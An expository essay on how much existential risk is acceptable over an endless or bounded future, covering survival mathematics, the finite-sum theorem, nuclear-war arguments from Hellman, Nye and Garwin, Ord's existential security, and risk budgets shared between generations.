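# Acceptable existential risk over time: total risk, discounting and learning

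## Risk per period, survival and total risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that destroys humanity's prospects just as completely and permanently. Philosophers, economists and risk analysts study how likely such events are, what a society should give up to make them less likely, and how much of the risk it may reasonably accept. The length of the future complicates the last question. A risk that looks small for one year or century recurs in the next, and nobody knows when it will end. Whether a level of risk is acceptable now may therefore depend on how long it will last and what comes after it.

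### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The definition above is close to the one in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic study of technology and survival. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord writes of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *What is existential security*, a forum post that collects and comments on passages from Ord's book, lists the forms this could take: extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

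Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will end some day whatever it does, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. The biological species is also the wrong thing to track, since our descendants might evolve into another species without anybody losing anything. And some outcomes would be about as bad even though people survive, such as a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world.

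The word "permanent" can be hard to apply in practice, because people living just after such a takeover could not be sure it would last. The mathematics leaves out this uncertainty and treats the catastrophe as a single event that either has or has not happened by a given date.

### From one period to the whole future

If we divide the future into periods, such as years or centuries, the per-period risk, r_t, is the probability of an existential catastrophe in period t, given survival up to t. If this risk is 1% in every century, the probability, seen from today, that the catastrophe falls in the hundredth century is only about 0.37%, because humanity would first have to survive the previous 99. The people alive in that century would still face a risk of 1%.

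To survive T periods humanity must survive each of them, so the survival probability is a product:

S_T = (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_T)

If the risk is 0.1% a year, the probability of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the risk per century is about 9.5%. Adding the hundred annual risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe can happen in a later year only if none has happened before. This error hardly matters for small risks, but at 1% a year, addition gives a risk of 100% per century instead of the correct figure of about 63%.

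| Constant risk per year | Risk per century | Risk per 1,000 years | Average time to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% | 0.11% | 870,000 years |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | 100 years |

Two of these rows correspond to published figures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk in their simulation at about 0.1% a year, to match an often-cited number from the economist Nicholas Stern. They also report an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. That estimate is based on the record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species last. The first figure is about 870 times the second, and the difference consists of risks that people create.

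The last column uses the rule that if the risk per period is constant at r, the average wait until catastrophe is 1/r periods. *What is existential security* quotes a passage in which Ord uses this rule. At a steady 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is 5% of the time it has already survived. However, its chance of lasting that long is only 37%, and its chance of survival falls below 50% after 69 centuries.

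Economists usually let time run continuously, and replace the per-period risk with a hazard rate, δ_t: the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Over a very short stretch dt the chance of survival is 1 − δ_t dt, which is almost exactly e^(−δ_t dt). Multiplying many such factors together means adding their exponents, so the survival probability becomes

S_t = e^(−∫δ_s ds), with the integral running from 0 to t.

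When the per-period risk r is small, it nearly equals the constant hazard rate δ. Since δ = −ln(1 − r), a per-period risk of 1% corresponds to a hazard rate of 1.005% per period.

Now let the integral run over all future time. Its value is the cumulative risk, X, which is the area under the curve of the hazard rate. The probability of long-run survival is

S_∞ = e^(−X)

and the probability that the catastrophe ever happens is 1 − e^(−X). In spite of its name, cumulative risk is not a probability, and it can be larger than 1. An X of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance that the catastrophe ever happens, an X of 1 means 63%, and an X of 3 means 95%. Only an infinite X makes the catastrophe certain, and a positive hazard rate that never changes produces exactly that, which is why so much turns on whether the rate falls, and how quickly.

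The formula applies when the path of the hazard rate is known. Someone unsure which of several paths is the true one has to calculate survival for each and then average the results. Surviving "for ever" is also an idealisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risks out of X, so S_∞ is the chance that humanity avoids destroying itself and survives until a natural catastrophe ends it.

### Risk from a state and risk from a transition

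So far we have measured risk per period of time, which is the right approach for some dangers. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid impact. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because the exposure is a year longer. This is state risk, the risk of being in a certain condition. Human-made conditions can carry it too. A world in which many people know how to engineer pathogens is at risk every year that the knowledge is widespread and the defences are poor.

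Transition risk comes from moving to a new condition. The EA Forum credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example. On its account, the danger begins with the transition, and its total size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The slides by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, add the example of a virology laboratory doing frontier research.

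Changing the pace affects transition risk and state risk differently. Ten risky experiments, each with a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, carry a total risk of about 9.6% whether humanity does them all within a decade or spreads them over a thousand years. In a state with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand. Taking no risky steps therefore avoids transition risk but doesn't stop state risk from accumulating. A risk schedule, a rule that sets the risk allowed in each period, indefinitely, can cover both kinds, but the transition risk in each period depends on how many steps people choose to take in it.

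### Three meanings of "acceptable"

People who call a risk acceptable can mean quite different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Risk can be acceptable in the sense that it fits under a ceiling on total risk. Ord writes in *The Precipice*, as quoted in *What is existential security*, of a "strict risk budget over our entire future", which all generations must share. On this view, whether one century's risk is acceptable depends on the risk in other centuries. A 1% risk this century may be acceptable if later centuries are much safer, but not if they each carry the same risk.

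Regulators mean something else. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose remit includes sites that hold dangerous chemicals, issued *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular since withdrawn. Under it, inspectors put an individual's annual risk of death into one of three bands. The operator must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, keeping to established good practice is normally enough. Risks between the two are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that the operator must adopt any reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

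The country's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the same principle and a numerical cut-off. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the company that holds a nuclear site licence stays responsible for the site until the remaining radioactivity poses a risk of death below one in a million a year to the person most at risk.

Neither agency wrote these rules with extinction in mind, though ONR has a separate target for large accidents, which covers those that kill 100 or more people. A threshold per year does not depend on how much risk people ran last year or will run in the next. This matters little for an individual, because a life is short. A risk of one in a million a year gives a total risk of 0.008% over 80 years, but the same annual risk of extinction gives a total of 63% over a million years.

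Regulators' demands can also tighten with time. HSE expects periodic reviews of risks in the middle band, in case new knowledge or techniques have made further reductions practicable. The allowed risk then falls because safety has become cheaper or better understood, not because an allowance for total risk is running out.

The remaining meaning comes from decision theory, where a risk is acceptable if taking it is worth it in expected value. Write V for the continuation value, the expected value of the future from a given date on if no catastrophe has happened by then. Suppose a project would add a gain G to that future, but brings a probability r of an existential catastrophe, which would reduce the value to zero. Going ahead is worth (1 − r)(V + G) in expectation, and declining is worth V. The two are equal at

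r = G / (V + G)

The break-even risk is the highest risk worth taking for a given gain. If the gain equals 1% of the value of the future, the break-even risk is just under 1%. The calculation sets no limit on total risk, so similar projects could pass the same test next century and in every century after that.

The three standards can easily conflict over the same risk, so people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Under a 10% ceiling on total risk, a steady risk of 1% a century becomes unacceptable in the eleventh century, when the accumulated probability passes the limit. It fails a threshold of one in a million a year from the start, because extinction kills everyone alive and 1% a century is about 100 in a million a year. On expected value, it is acceptable as long as each century's gain is worth slightly more than 1% of everything still to come.

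### What the future is worth: ρ and γ

The size of V, and with it the break-even risk, depends heavily on two parameters from economics.

Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. At a ρ of 2% a year, welfare a century from now has about 14% of the weight of the same welfare today; at zero it has full weight. A high ρ gives the distant future almost no weight, so losing it counts for little in the calculation.

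The curvature of utility, γ, describes how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches an upper limit. For example, when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last.

If γ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so a rich society has little left to gain from more consumption and a great deal to lose in a catastrophe. It therefore has reason to give up some consumption for safety, which is the mechanism behind Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of growth and risk. If γ is below 1, welfare can rise without limit, and a further gain may always seem large enough to justify risking a catastrophe.

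### The open question

If the future had a known end, we could set the annual risk by roughly dividing the acceptable total risk by the number of years left. *What is existential security* gives an example in which the death of the last stars, or some other outer limit, ends the future in a trillion years, and humanity holds the risk at 1 in 100 trillion a year until then. The total risk is about 1%, although the annual risk never falls. This method fails if the future has no fixed end, because any constant risk, however small, has unlimited time to add up. Which risk schedules are acceptable in that case?

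## Why constant risk ends in catastrophe, and when falling risk does not

If the risk of catastrophe stays constant in an endless future, the risks from each period add up without limit, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. A falling risk leaves some chance that catastrophe never happens, but only if the risk falls fast enough for the total to stay finite.

### The finite-sum theorem

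Suppose every r_t is below 1, so no single period is sure to be fatal. Then the probability of long-run survival, S_∞, is positive exactly when the sum r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + … is finite.

The proof starts with the case of an infinite sum. For any risk r, 1 − r is no larger than e^(−r), so the survival product satisfies

S_T ≤ e^(−(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T))

As the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero and S_T must go with it.

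Now suppose the sum is finite. Then the risks after some date add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one of these periods is at most the sum of their risks, so if people survive to that date, the chance that catastrophe never comes is more than one half. The chance of surviving to that date is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. S_∞ is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero.

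With a constant risk of one in a trillion, every trillion periods add another 1 to the sum, so it has no limit.

The danger need not even recur in every period. Steel (2014), in *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy*, a mathematical note on how populations die out, assumes only that at every date the survivors face at least a fixed probability ε that the event will happen at some later time. Let P be the probability that it ever happens, and p_n the probability that it has happened by period n. Then

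P ≥ p_n + ε(1 − p_n)

As n grows, p_n approaches P, so the inequality becomes P ≥ P + ε(1 − P), which can hold only if P is 1.

Steel's result implies that if every generation leaves the next a future with a 10% total risk of catastrophe, catastrophe is certain, even though nobody can say when it will come. Humanity has a real chance of surviving for ever only if the total risk still ahead of the survivors shrinks towards zero.

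### Testing some schedules

All the schedules below start with a risk of 1% in the first period. A period can be a year or a century.

| Risk in each period | Sum of all risks | Survival after 100 periods | Survival after 1 million periods | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | infinite | 36.6% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1%/t | infinite | 94.9% | 86.6% | 0 |
| 1% in periods 1, 10, 100, 1,000 …; otherwise zero | infinite | 97.0% | 93.2% | 0 |
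| 1%/t² | 0.016 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% … (a tenth lower each period) | 0.1 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% … in periods 1, 10, 100 …; otherwise zero | 0.02 | 98.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

A risk can fall towards zero and still make catastrophe certain, as it does under the schedule 1%/t. By the millionth period the risk is only one in 100 million. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The chance of survival therefore falls towards zero, but so slowly that it doesn't drop below one half for about 7 × 10^29 periods.

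The risk doesn't have to fall steadily either. In the last schedule it jumps up from zero again and again, but the jumps shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The order of the risks doesn't affect S_∞. If the risks 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on came in a different order, the chance of surviving for ever would still be 90.5%.

In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) consider a risk that falls in proportion to 1/t^α. The risks add up to a finite total only if α is above 1. A finite total can still leave a high chance of catastrophe. If the risk starts at 1% and α is 1.01, the total is about 1, and the chance of surviving for ever is only about 37%.

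The table also gives a reason for caution about conclusions that depend on risk continuing for ever. A 1% spike in risk in periods 1, 10, 100 and so on eventually makes catastrophe certain, while a risk that starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each period does not. But the spikes are safer over the first million periods, so anyone planning only that far ahead should prefer them.

### Certain extinction with an infinite expected future

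The expected length of humanity's future is a weaker measure of safety than its chance of surviving for ever. Any positive chance of surviving for ever makes the expected length infinite, but the expected length can be infinite even when that chance is zero.

The expected number of periods that humanity survives is S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + …, where S_T is the probability of surviving through period T. If r_t, the risk in period t, falls roughly as a/t for some positive constant a, then S_T shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^a. Extinction is then certain eventually, because the risks have an infinite sum. But if a is 1 or less, the survival probabilities also have an infinite sum, so the expected survival time is infinite.

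If the risks in successive periods are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving T periods is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1), which equals 1/(T + 1). Half of all civilisations facing these risks would be gone after one period and 99% after 99 periods, but their average lifetime would still be infinite because a tiny minority last so long. With the somewhat higher risks 2/3, 2/4, 2/5 and so on, where a is 2, the average lifetime is exactly one period.

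So maximising expected duration gives no reason to prefer a risk of 1%/t² to a risk of 1%/t. Expected duration is infinite in both cases, though the chance of surviving for ever is zero with 1%/t and 98.4% with 1%/t².

### From the theorem to a demand on policy

The theorem by itself does not say what anyone should do. The usual argument that acceptable risk must fall has four premises:

1. The future has no fixed end.
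2. The loss in an existential catastrophe is permanent.
3. A per-period risk that stays above some positive floor makes the catastrophe certain.
4. We ought to keep a good chance of never suffering it.

To avoid eventual catastrophe, the per-period risk must therefore not stay above any fixed positive level. It must also fall fast enough that the risks over all periods have a finite sum. A risk of 1%/t in period t falls towards zero but still ends in catastrophe, because its sum is infinite. For a good chance of survival, the sum must also be small. A 90% chance of surviving for ever requires a sum of no more than about 0.105.

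Permanence matters because people can live with knowing a disaster will happen if they can recover from it. A city on a fault line will eventually have another large earthquake, and its inhabitants will rebuild. After a permanent loss, nobody is left to rebuild, so a single occurrence means losing every later period too.

### Snow's certainty and Hellman's roulette

Early versions of the argument were about nuclear war. In his speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow claimed to know "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. He warned that without an agreement on nuclear tests, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. Joseph Nye's *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023) dates the claim to 1960 and reports it more strongly, as the "mathematical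 certainty" of nuclear war within a decade.

Snow's ten-year deadline doesn't follow from the mathematics. A constant annual risk makes an explosion certain in the long run, but how soon it is likely depends on the size of the risk. A 95% chance within ten years would require an annual risk of about 26%, and Snow gave no estimate of that risk. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is strong evidence against an annual risk of nuclear war that high, but a lower constant risk would make war just as certain in the long run.

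In his 1985 article *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman described the world as always being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. It entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and returned to armed defence in 1918 and 1945. He argued that nuclear weapons had made such a return impossible, so global war was now an absorbing state, one that a system can enter but never leave. If the yearly chance of entering that state is constant and above zero, the world will eventually enter it.

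He compared the risk to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of being shot is about 17% on the first pull of the trigger, 67% within six pulls and 97% within 20. In a later essay, *Nuclear War*, Hellman adds that a revolver with more chambers only delays the result. Someone who plays once a day with 600 chambers may live for several years, but the chance of dying in the first month is about 5%. He counts every small war, computer error and false alert as another pull of the trigger.

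He also wrote there that neither freezing nor halving the arsenals would change the outcome. If the risk is constant, he was right. A single reform that halves the risk in every later year doubles the average wait for a catastrophe, but the yearly risks still add up to infinity, so a catastrophe is still certain eventually.

Catastrophe is not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. Hellman's 1985 article wrongly said that war was inevitable as long as its probability stayed above zero, whether or not that probability varied with time. Suppose the player starts with six chambers and adds one empty chamber before each new pull. His chance of survival is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × …, which shrinks to zero. But if he doubles the number of chambers each time, to 12, 24, 48 and so on, he has about a 70% chance of never being shot, although every pull carries some risk.

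As a remedy, Hellman proposed a third state, a "world beyond war", which would also be absorbing and would bring the risk to zero. The doubling revolver shows that catastrophe could be avoided without reaching zero risk, provided the risk never stops falling.

His premise that the catastrophe would be permanent was weaker than his mathematics. He did not claim that science had established it. Research on nuclear winter, in which smoke and dust from a war block out the sun, suggested that civilisation might not recover, and he argued that policy should assume the worst, as engineers do when lives are at stake. Nye thinks an accidental war might stay limited and even lead to precautions against a larger one. That would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, but would not by itself avoid the theorem's conclusion. If there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and civilisation never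 recovers from one such war in a hundred, the annual existential risk is about 0.01%. If that risk never changes, the catastrophe is still certain to happen eventually, after an average wait of 10,000 years.

### Whether the odds must be independent

Nye mainly objects to comparing the risk of war to coin flips and revolvers. Coin tosses are independent, but human interactions are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. He thinks war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962 and had taught or terrified the leaders involved.

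He may well be right about 1963, but the theorem does not assume independence. The per-period risk r_t is conditional on survival up to t. If surviving one crisis makes the next year safer, the next year's r_t is lower, and the product of the conditional survival chances is still exactly the chance of surviving every period, even when the periods are dependent. Steel avoids assuming independence for the same reason.

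Learning can change whether the risk stays above a floor, depending on how long the lessons last. In an invented case, each year brings a 10% chance of a grave crisis, and one crisis in three ends in catastrophe, which is the low end of the odds that President Kennedy reportedly gave for war in 1962. The average wait for the catastrophe is then 30 years. If every crisis that humanity survives frightens its leaders into ten years of perfect safety, each year's risk depends strongly on what happened in earlier years, but the average wait rises only to 50 years and eventual catastrophe remains certain. If instead each survived crisis permanently halves the chance that the next one is fatal, humanity has a 47% chance of surviving forever, however often crises occur.

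Nye's account of the coin-flip argument also contains a numerical error. He says that a 1% chance of nuclear war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. At a constant risk it becomes about 87%, and reaching 99% takes more than 18,000 years. He also reports that halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. That is true, but it doesn't support the claim that war is inevitable. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total probability of war over all time is only 2%.

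He also objects to the ethical premise, doubting that we can add up the interests of unknown people over many centuries. He argues that we owe them roughly equal access to important values such as life and liberty, which requires a high chance of survival but not the absence of risk. A shorter version of the essay, The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), uses the phrase "equal chances of survival".

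In an endless future, if every generation has a 99% chance of surviving its own time, all generations face the same risk, but catastrophe is certain eventually. Giving each generation an equal share of risk is then incompatible with giving humanity as a whole a good chance of survival, which is one reason why it is hard to divide a risk budget between generations.

### Garwin, Ord and the speed of the fall

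Nye does accept a schedule that avoids this result. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, from a discussion that *Harper's Magazine* published in June 1985. Garwin supposed that the probability of nuclear war was 1% that year and that each later year's risk would be 80% of the previous one. The risks form a geometric series:

1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + … = 1%/(1 − 0.8) = 5%

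Garwin gave this 5% as the probability of nuclear war for all time. Exact multiplication of the survival chances gives 4.9%. Nye comments that people can live moral lives with such a probability.

In general, if the risk starts at r_1 and each period's risk is b times the last, the sum is r_1/(1 − b). *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a theoretical paper on how anything from data to a civilisation could last indefinitely, expresses this as "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the entire future. On Garwin's schedule, the entire future from 1985 would be about as dangerous as five years at the 1985 level.

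A slower fall in risk makes catastrophe much more likely. Steel notes that an accident may never happen if its probability drops by 1% of its current value each year. If the first year's risk is 1%, the entire future is as dangerous as 100 years at a constant 1%, and the chance that the accident never happens is about 37%. With an annual drop of 0.1%, that chance is only about 0.004%, even though this schedule passes the finite-sum test like the others.

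Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, studied such reductions more generally. If the risk falls by the same proportion each year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. But if that proportion itself shrinks at a constant rate, war becomes certain, because the risk never falls below some positive level. Suppose that safety work cuts the risk by 20% in the first year, 18% in the second and 16.2% in the third, with each cut a tenth smaller than the last. The risk keeps falling, but it levels off at about 12% of its starting value. This follows from applying the finite-sum theorem to the cuts. The share of the original risk that remains is a product of terms (1 − cut), and if the cuts have a finite sum, that product does not approach zero.

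Garwin's schedule is demanding. If the world had followed it since 1985, the annual risk of nuclear war would be about one in a million in 2026. In a 2021 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman rejected that figure as too low. It would mean that nuclear deterrence could work for about a million years, which he found far too optimistic given the record of near misses. He was more careful about time than he had been in 1985, and estimated the risk for the next year only, because major events would change it over longer periods. Such events can raise the risk. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine, and once a year during it.

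In *The Precipice*, Ord applies the same mathematics to existential risk as a whole, measured by the century. If the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth in each later century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is 90.46%. Ord calls the goal existential security, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. He wants humanity to make this century's risk very low and then keep reducing it. He does not ask for zero risk, which he thinks is impossible.

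Existential security has to mean that the total risk over all time is small. "Low and stays low" describes this only loosely, because a low constant risk is not enough, and neither is a risk that keeps falling for ever, as the schedule 1%/t shows. The initial risk and the date when the decline begins matter as much as the speed of the decline. If the risk is 10% in the first century and falls by a tenth each century after that, the chance of surviving for ever is 36%. If humanity spends 50 centuries at 1% before the decline in Ord's example begins, the chance is 55%.

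Whether anybody can bring about such a decline, and keep it going, is a question about institutions and technology that these calculations leave open.

### Futures that come to an end

The premise of an endless future is easy to dispute, since stars burn out. The earlier trillion-year example, with its tiny constant risk, is a sound counterexample to the claim that acceptable risk must keep falling forever.

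A known end date makes less difference to policy than it may seem, because risk would not have to keep falling forever but would still have to fall enormously once. To keep total risk at 1%, a constant annual risk could be at most 1 in 100 million for a future of a million years, and 1 in 100 billion for a billion years. If the present risk is around 0.1% a year, the figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, it would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 even for a million-year future, and by a factor of 100 billion for a trillion-year one.

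The method is also sensitive to errors in estimating how long the universe will remain habitable. If humanity sets a constant risk that adds up to 1% over a trillion years, but the universe remains habitable for ten trillion, the total risk is nearly 10%.

### The risk that nature imposes

Even a society that had removed every danger of its own making would still face asteroids, supervolcanoes and unidentified natural threats. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates that this natural risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, the bound mentioned earlier. The estimate is based on the survival of the genus *Homo* for about two million years. At any higher constant rate, the chance of surviving that long would be less than 10%.

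The bound depends on which record one uses. *Homo sapiens* alone has survived for at least 200,000 years, which gives a bound of 1 in 87,000 by the same standard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could rule out with near certainty only rates above 1 in 14,000, using a likelihood of one in a million as the cut-off. They used data on other mammals and on natural catastrophes only as checks. These bounds do not apply to nuclear war, engineered pathogens or other dangers that our ancestors did not face.

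The true natural risk may be far lower than this upper bound. But if it is constant and positive, the annual extinction risk can never fall below it, and the theorem applies. At exactly 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of a natural extinction within a million years would be 68%. In that case, restraint with dangerous technology cannot by itself keep S_∞ above zero. Humanity would also have to reduce the natural risk, for example by learning to deflect asteroids, and keep reducing it.

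A more modest aim is that humanity should not destroy itself before nature ends its history. In this case a constant human-made risk no longer makes a human-made catastrophe certain, because a natural one may come first. If the human-made hazard rate is δ and the natural rate is μ, and both are constant, the probability that the human-made catastrophe comes first is

δ/(δ + μ)

If the human-made rate δ equals the natural rate μ, the probability that a human-made catastrophe comes first is one half. To keep that probability to 10% or less, δ must be no more than a ninth of μ. Even if the natural rate is as high as 1 in 870,000 a year, the human-made rate can be at most about 1 in 7.8 million a year, and a lower natural rate would lower that limit. At a human-made rate of 0.1% a year, the probability is 99.9%.

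### Settlements that fail independently

Humanity might lower the floor by living in several places, so that losing one would not mean losing them all. Eubanks works out a simple case for copies of data on hard drives, which he extends in principle to living things. In year n there are n copies, each with a probability q of failing during the year, and the owner replaces any that fail as long as one survives. The data are lost only if all the copies fail in the same year, which has probability q^n. These probabilities form a geometric series with a finite sum, so adding one copy a year is enough to give the data a chance of lasting for ever. Even with q at 50%, that chance is 29%.

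Sandberg and Armstrong show that far fewer copies are enough, because the number need only grow with the logarithm of time. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of failing in any century, and the number of settlements is twice the base-10 logarithm of the number of centuries. That gives two settlements in century 10, four in century 100 and twelve in the millionth century. The chance of losing all of them in century t is then about 1/t², or one in a trillion in the millionth century. The sum of these chances over all centuries is finite.

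Duplication also keeps the total risk low under the schedule 1%/t. If two settlements face this risk independently, and survivors refound a lost settlement before the next period, the chance of losing both in period t is 0.01%/t², and the total for all time is less than 0.02%.

Independence is a strong assumption here. Eubanks points out that if there is any constant probability of something destroying every copy at once, the probability of long-run survival goes back to zero no matter how many copies exist. His example is a giant comet hitting the planet. Settlements on other planets would remove that danger, but Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks common to all copies to dominate in practice, because the chance that separate copies fail by coincidence soon becomes negligible. The copies might all depend on one unstable star, or on the same faulty system for detecting and replacing losses.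 Having several independent replacement systems would help with the second problem. Beyond that, more copies bring no further safety, and the shared risks must themselves meet the finite-sum test.

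## Dividing a fixed budget of risk between generations

One way to limit existential risk over an endless future is to fix the total and then divide it between generations. Ord's strict risk budget works this way, and he describes the budget as a non-renewable resource. He calls the aim existential sustainability, because a future in which accumulated risk climbs towards 100% cannot last.

Any finite budget passes the finite-sum test. Ord does not say what share each generation should get, but his example of a risk that falls by a tenth each century implies a division. The total risk is 10 percentage points, of which the first century uses one, the first ten centuries together use 6.5, and all later centuries share the remaining 3.5. Early generations get a large share of the budget, so this division needs some justification.

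### A worked allocation

An invented example shows where such a division could come from. Suppose the annual risks may add up to no more than 5%, and that safety is expensive. Holding a year's risk down to r costs the people of that year k/r, where k is a constant, so halving the risk doubles the cost. The benefit of running a risk of r is then −k/r. It is always negative, but it gets closer to zero as people allow more risk. A planner gives each year's benefit 98% of the weight of the year before, and solves this problem:

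maximise the sum of 0.98^t × (−k/r_t) over all years t = 0, 1, 2, …

subject to r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + … ≤ 5%

The marginal benefit of risk is what the people of a given year gain from being allowed slightly more of it, which here is k/r². On the best schedule, this benefit is the same in every year after discounting. Otherwise the planner could do better by moving some risk from a year where it is worth less to one where it is worth more. So 0.98^t × k/r_t² is the same for all t, and the marginal benefit must rise at the discount rate, about 2% a year. The economist Harold Hotelling found the same rule for mines in 1931. An owner will sell some ore and keep some in the ground only if its value, net of the cost of extraction, rises at the rate of interest.

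If k/r² rises by 2% a year, r falls by about 1% a year:

r_t = r_0 × 0.98^(t/2)

These risks add up to about 99.5 times r_0. If the total is 5%, the first-year risk is 0.05%. After a century, the allowed risk is 0.018% a year, and 3.2 of the 5 percentage points have been used. After a thousand years, the allowed risk is about one in 49 million a year. The constant k drops out, so it affects how much people pay for safety but not how they divide the risk.

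The allowed risk in each year depends heavily on how the benefit varies with risk. If the benefit is k ln r instead, with the same ceiling and discounting, the allowed risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 2% a year. The example also ignores that later people get their benefits only if humanity survives until then. Accounting for this under a 5% ceiling would lower the weight of later years by at most 5%.

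Without discounting, the problem has no solution over an endless future. The best plan for T years gives each year an equal share of the risk, 5%/T. But if the years never end, any equal share above zero adds up to more than the 5% ceiling, and a share of zero makes safety infinitely expensive. Any unequal schedule can be improved, because giving two years with different risks their average lowers their combined cost and leaves every other year unchanged. Early generations get the larger share in the example only because the planner discounts.

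### Does survival restore the budget?

The idea of a risk budget is puzzling because a generation that runs a risk and survives hasn't used anything up, as it would by burning oil. Suppose humanity allows itself 5 percentage points of existential risk, runs 3 of them over two centuries and survives. It is unclear whether it then has 2 points left or 5.

The ceiling's original purpose suggests that the survivors have 2 points left. The ceiling was meant to keep the chance of catastrophe, as estimated at the start, within 5%. If the survivors use only those 2 points, that chance is 4.9%, but if they give themselves 5 new points, it is nearly 8%.

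On the other hand, the survivors already know that the first two centuries went well. A second civilisation could have the same technology, population and possible futures, but have run no risk so far. It is hard to see why that civilisation may run 5 points of risk and the survivors only 2, particularly if the people who used up the other 3 died long ago.

But if every generation reasons like this, catastrophe is certain. On the schedule worked out above, each year uses about 1% of the remaining budget. Suppose planners reset the budget to 5% every year and draw up the best schedule again. Each year's planners correctly believe that their schedule, if followed for ever, would give humanity a 95% chance of never suffering the catastrophe, but the next year's planners replace it. The risk therefore stays at 0.05% a year, and the average wait for the catastrophe is about 2,000 years.

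If nobody ever resets the budget, past risks still constrain people. If the Cuban missile crisis had carried a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, then within two weeks it would have used up a budget of 5 percentage points that began in 1962. Every later generation would then have had to live without any existential risk, which Ord thinks is impossible.

A compromise would be to restore only part of the risk budget that the survivors have used. If each generation gets back half of the points the previous one used, the total over all time is at most 10 points instead of 5. The limit is the original ceiling divided by the share that is not restored, so restoring 90% allows 50 points in all, or roughly a 40% chance of catastrophe. This still penalizes people for their ancestors' gambles, though less severely, and there is no obvious reason to pick one share over another.

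### Why a ceiling can conflict with expected value

People who maximise expected value do not face this puzzle. When planning, they weight everything after year 50 by the probability of surviving that long. If they do survive, that probability becomes 1, which scales up the value of every plan for the later years by the same factor. The plan that looked best at the start therefore still looks best, however much risk they have already run.

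A ceiling set in advance can therefore lead to the opposite choice from maximizing expected value. Suppose a generation has no points left, and a new technology would raise the value of the whole future by 10% but has a 1% chance of ending it. The break-even risk is about 9%, so the technology is well worth having in expected value, but the ceiling rules it out. The ceiling would let a generation that still had all 5 points take the same 1% risk for a gain of only 0.1%, which would lower expected value.

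The conflict is worse when a risky step would make the future safer. If humanity faces a risk of 0.1% a year, and one step with a 1% chance of catastrophe would end that risk permanently, then waiting a thousand years is far more dangerous than taking the step. A generation with an allowance of 0.5% still could not take it. The problem here is more the division into separate allowances than the total budget, and a sensible planner would let that generation borrow from later ones. But if only 0.5% remains in the whole budget, every available course exceeds it, and a ceiling alone gives no basis for choosing among them.

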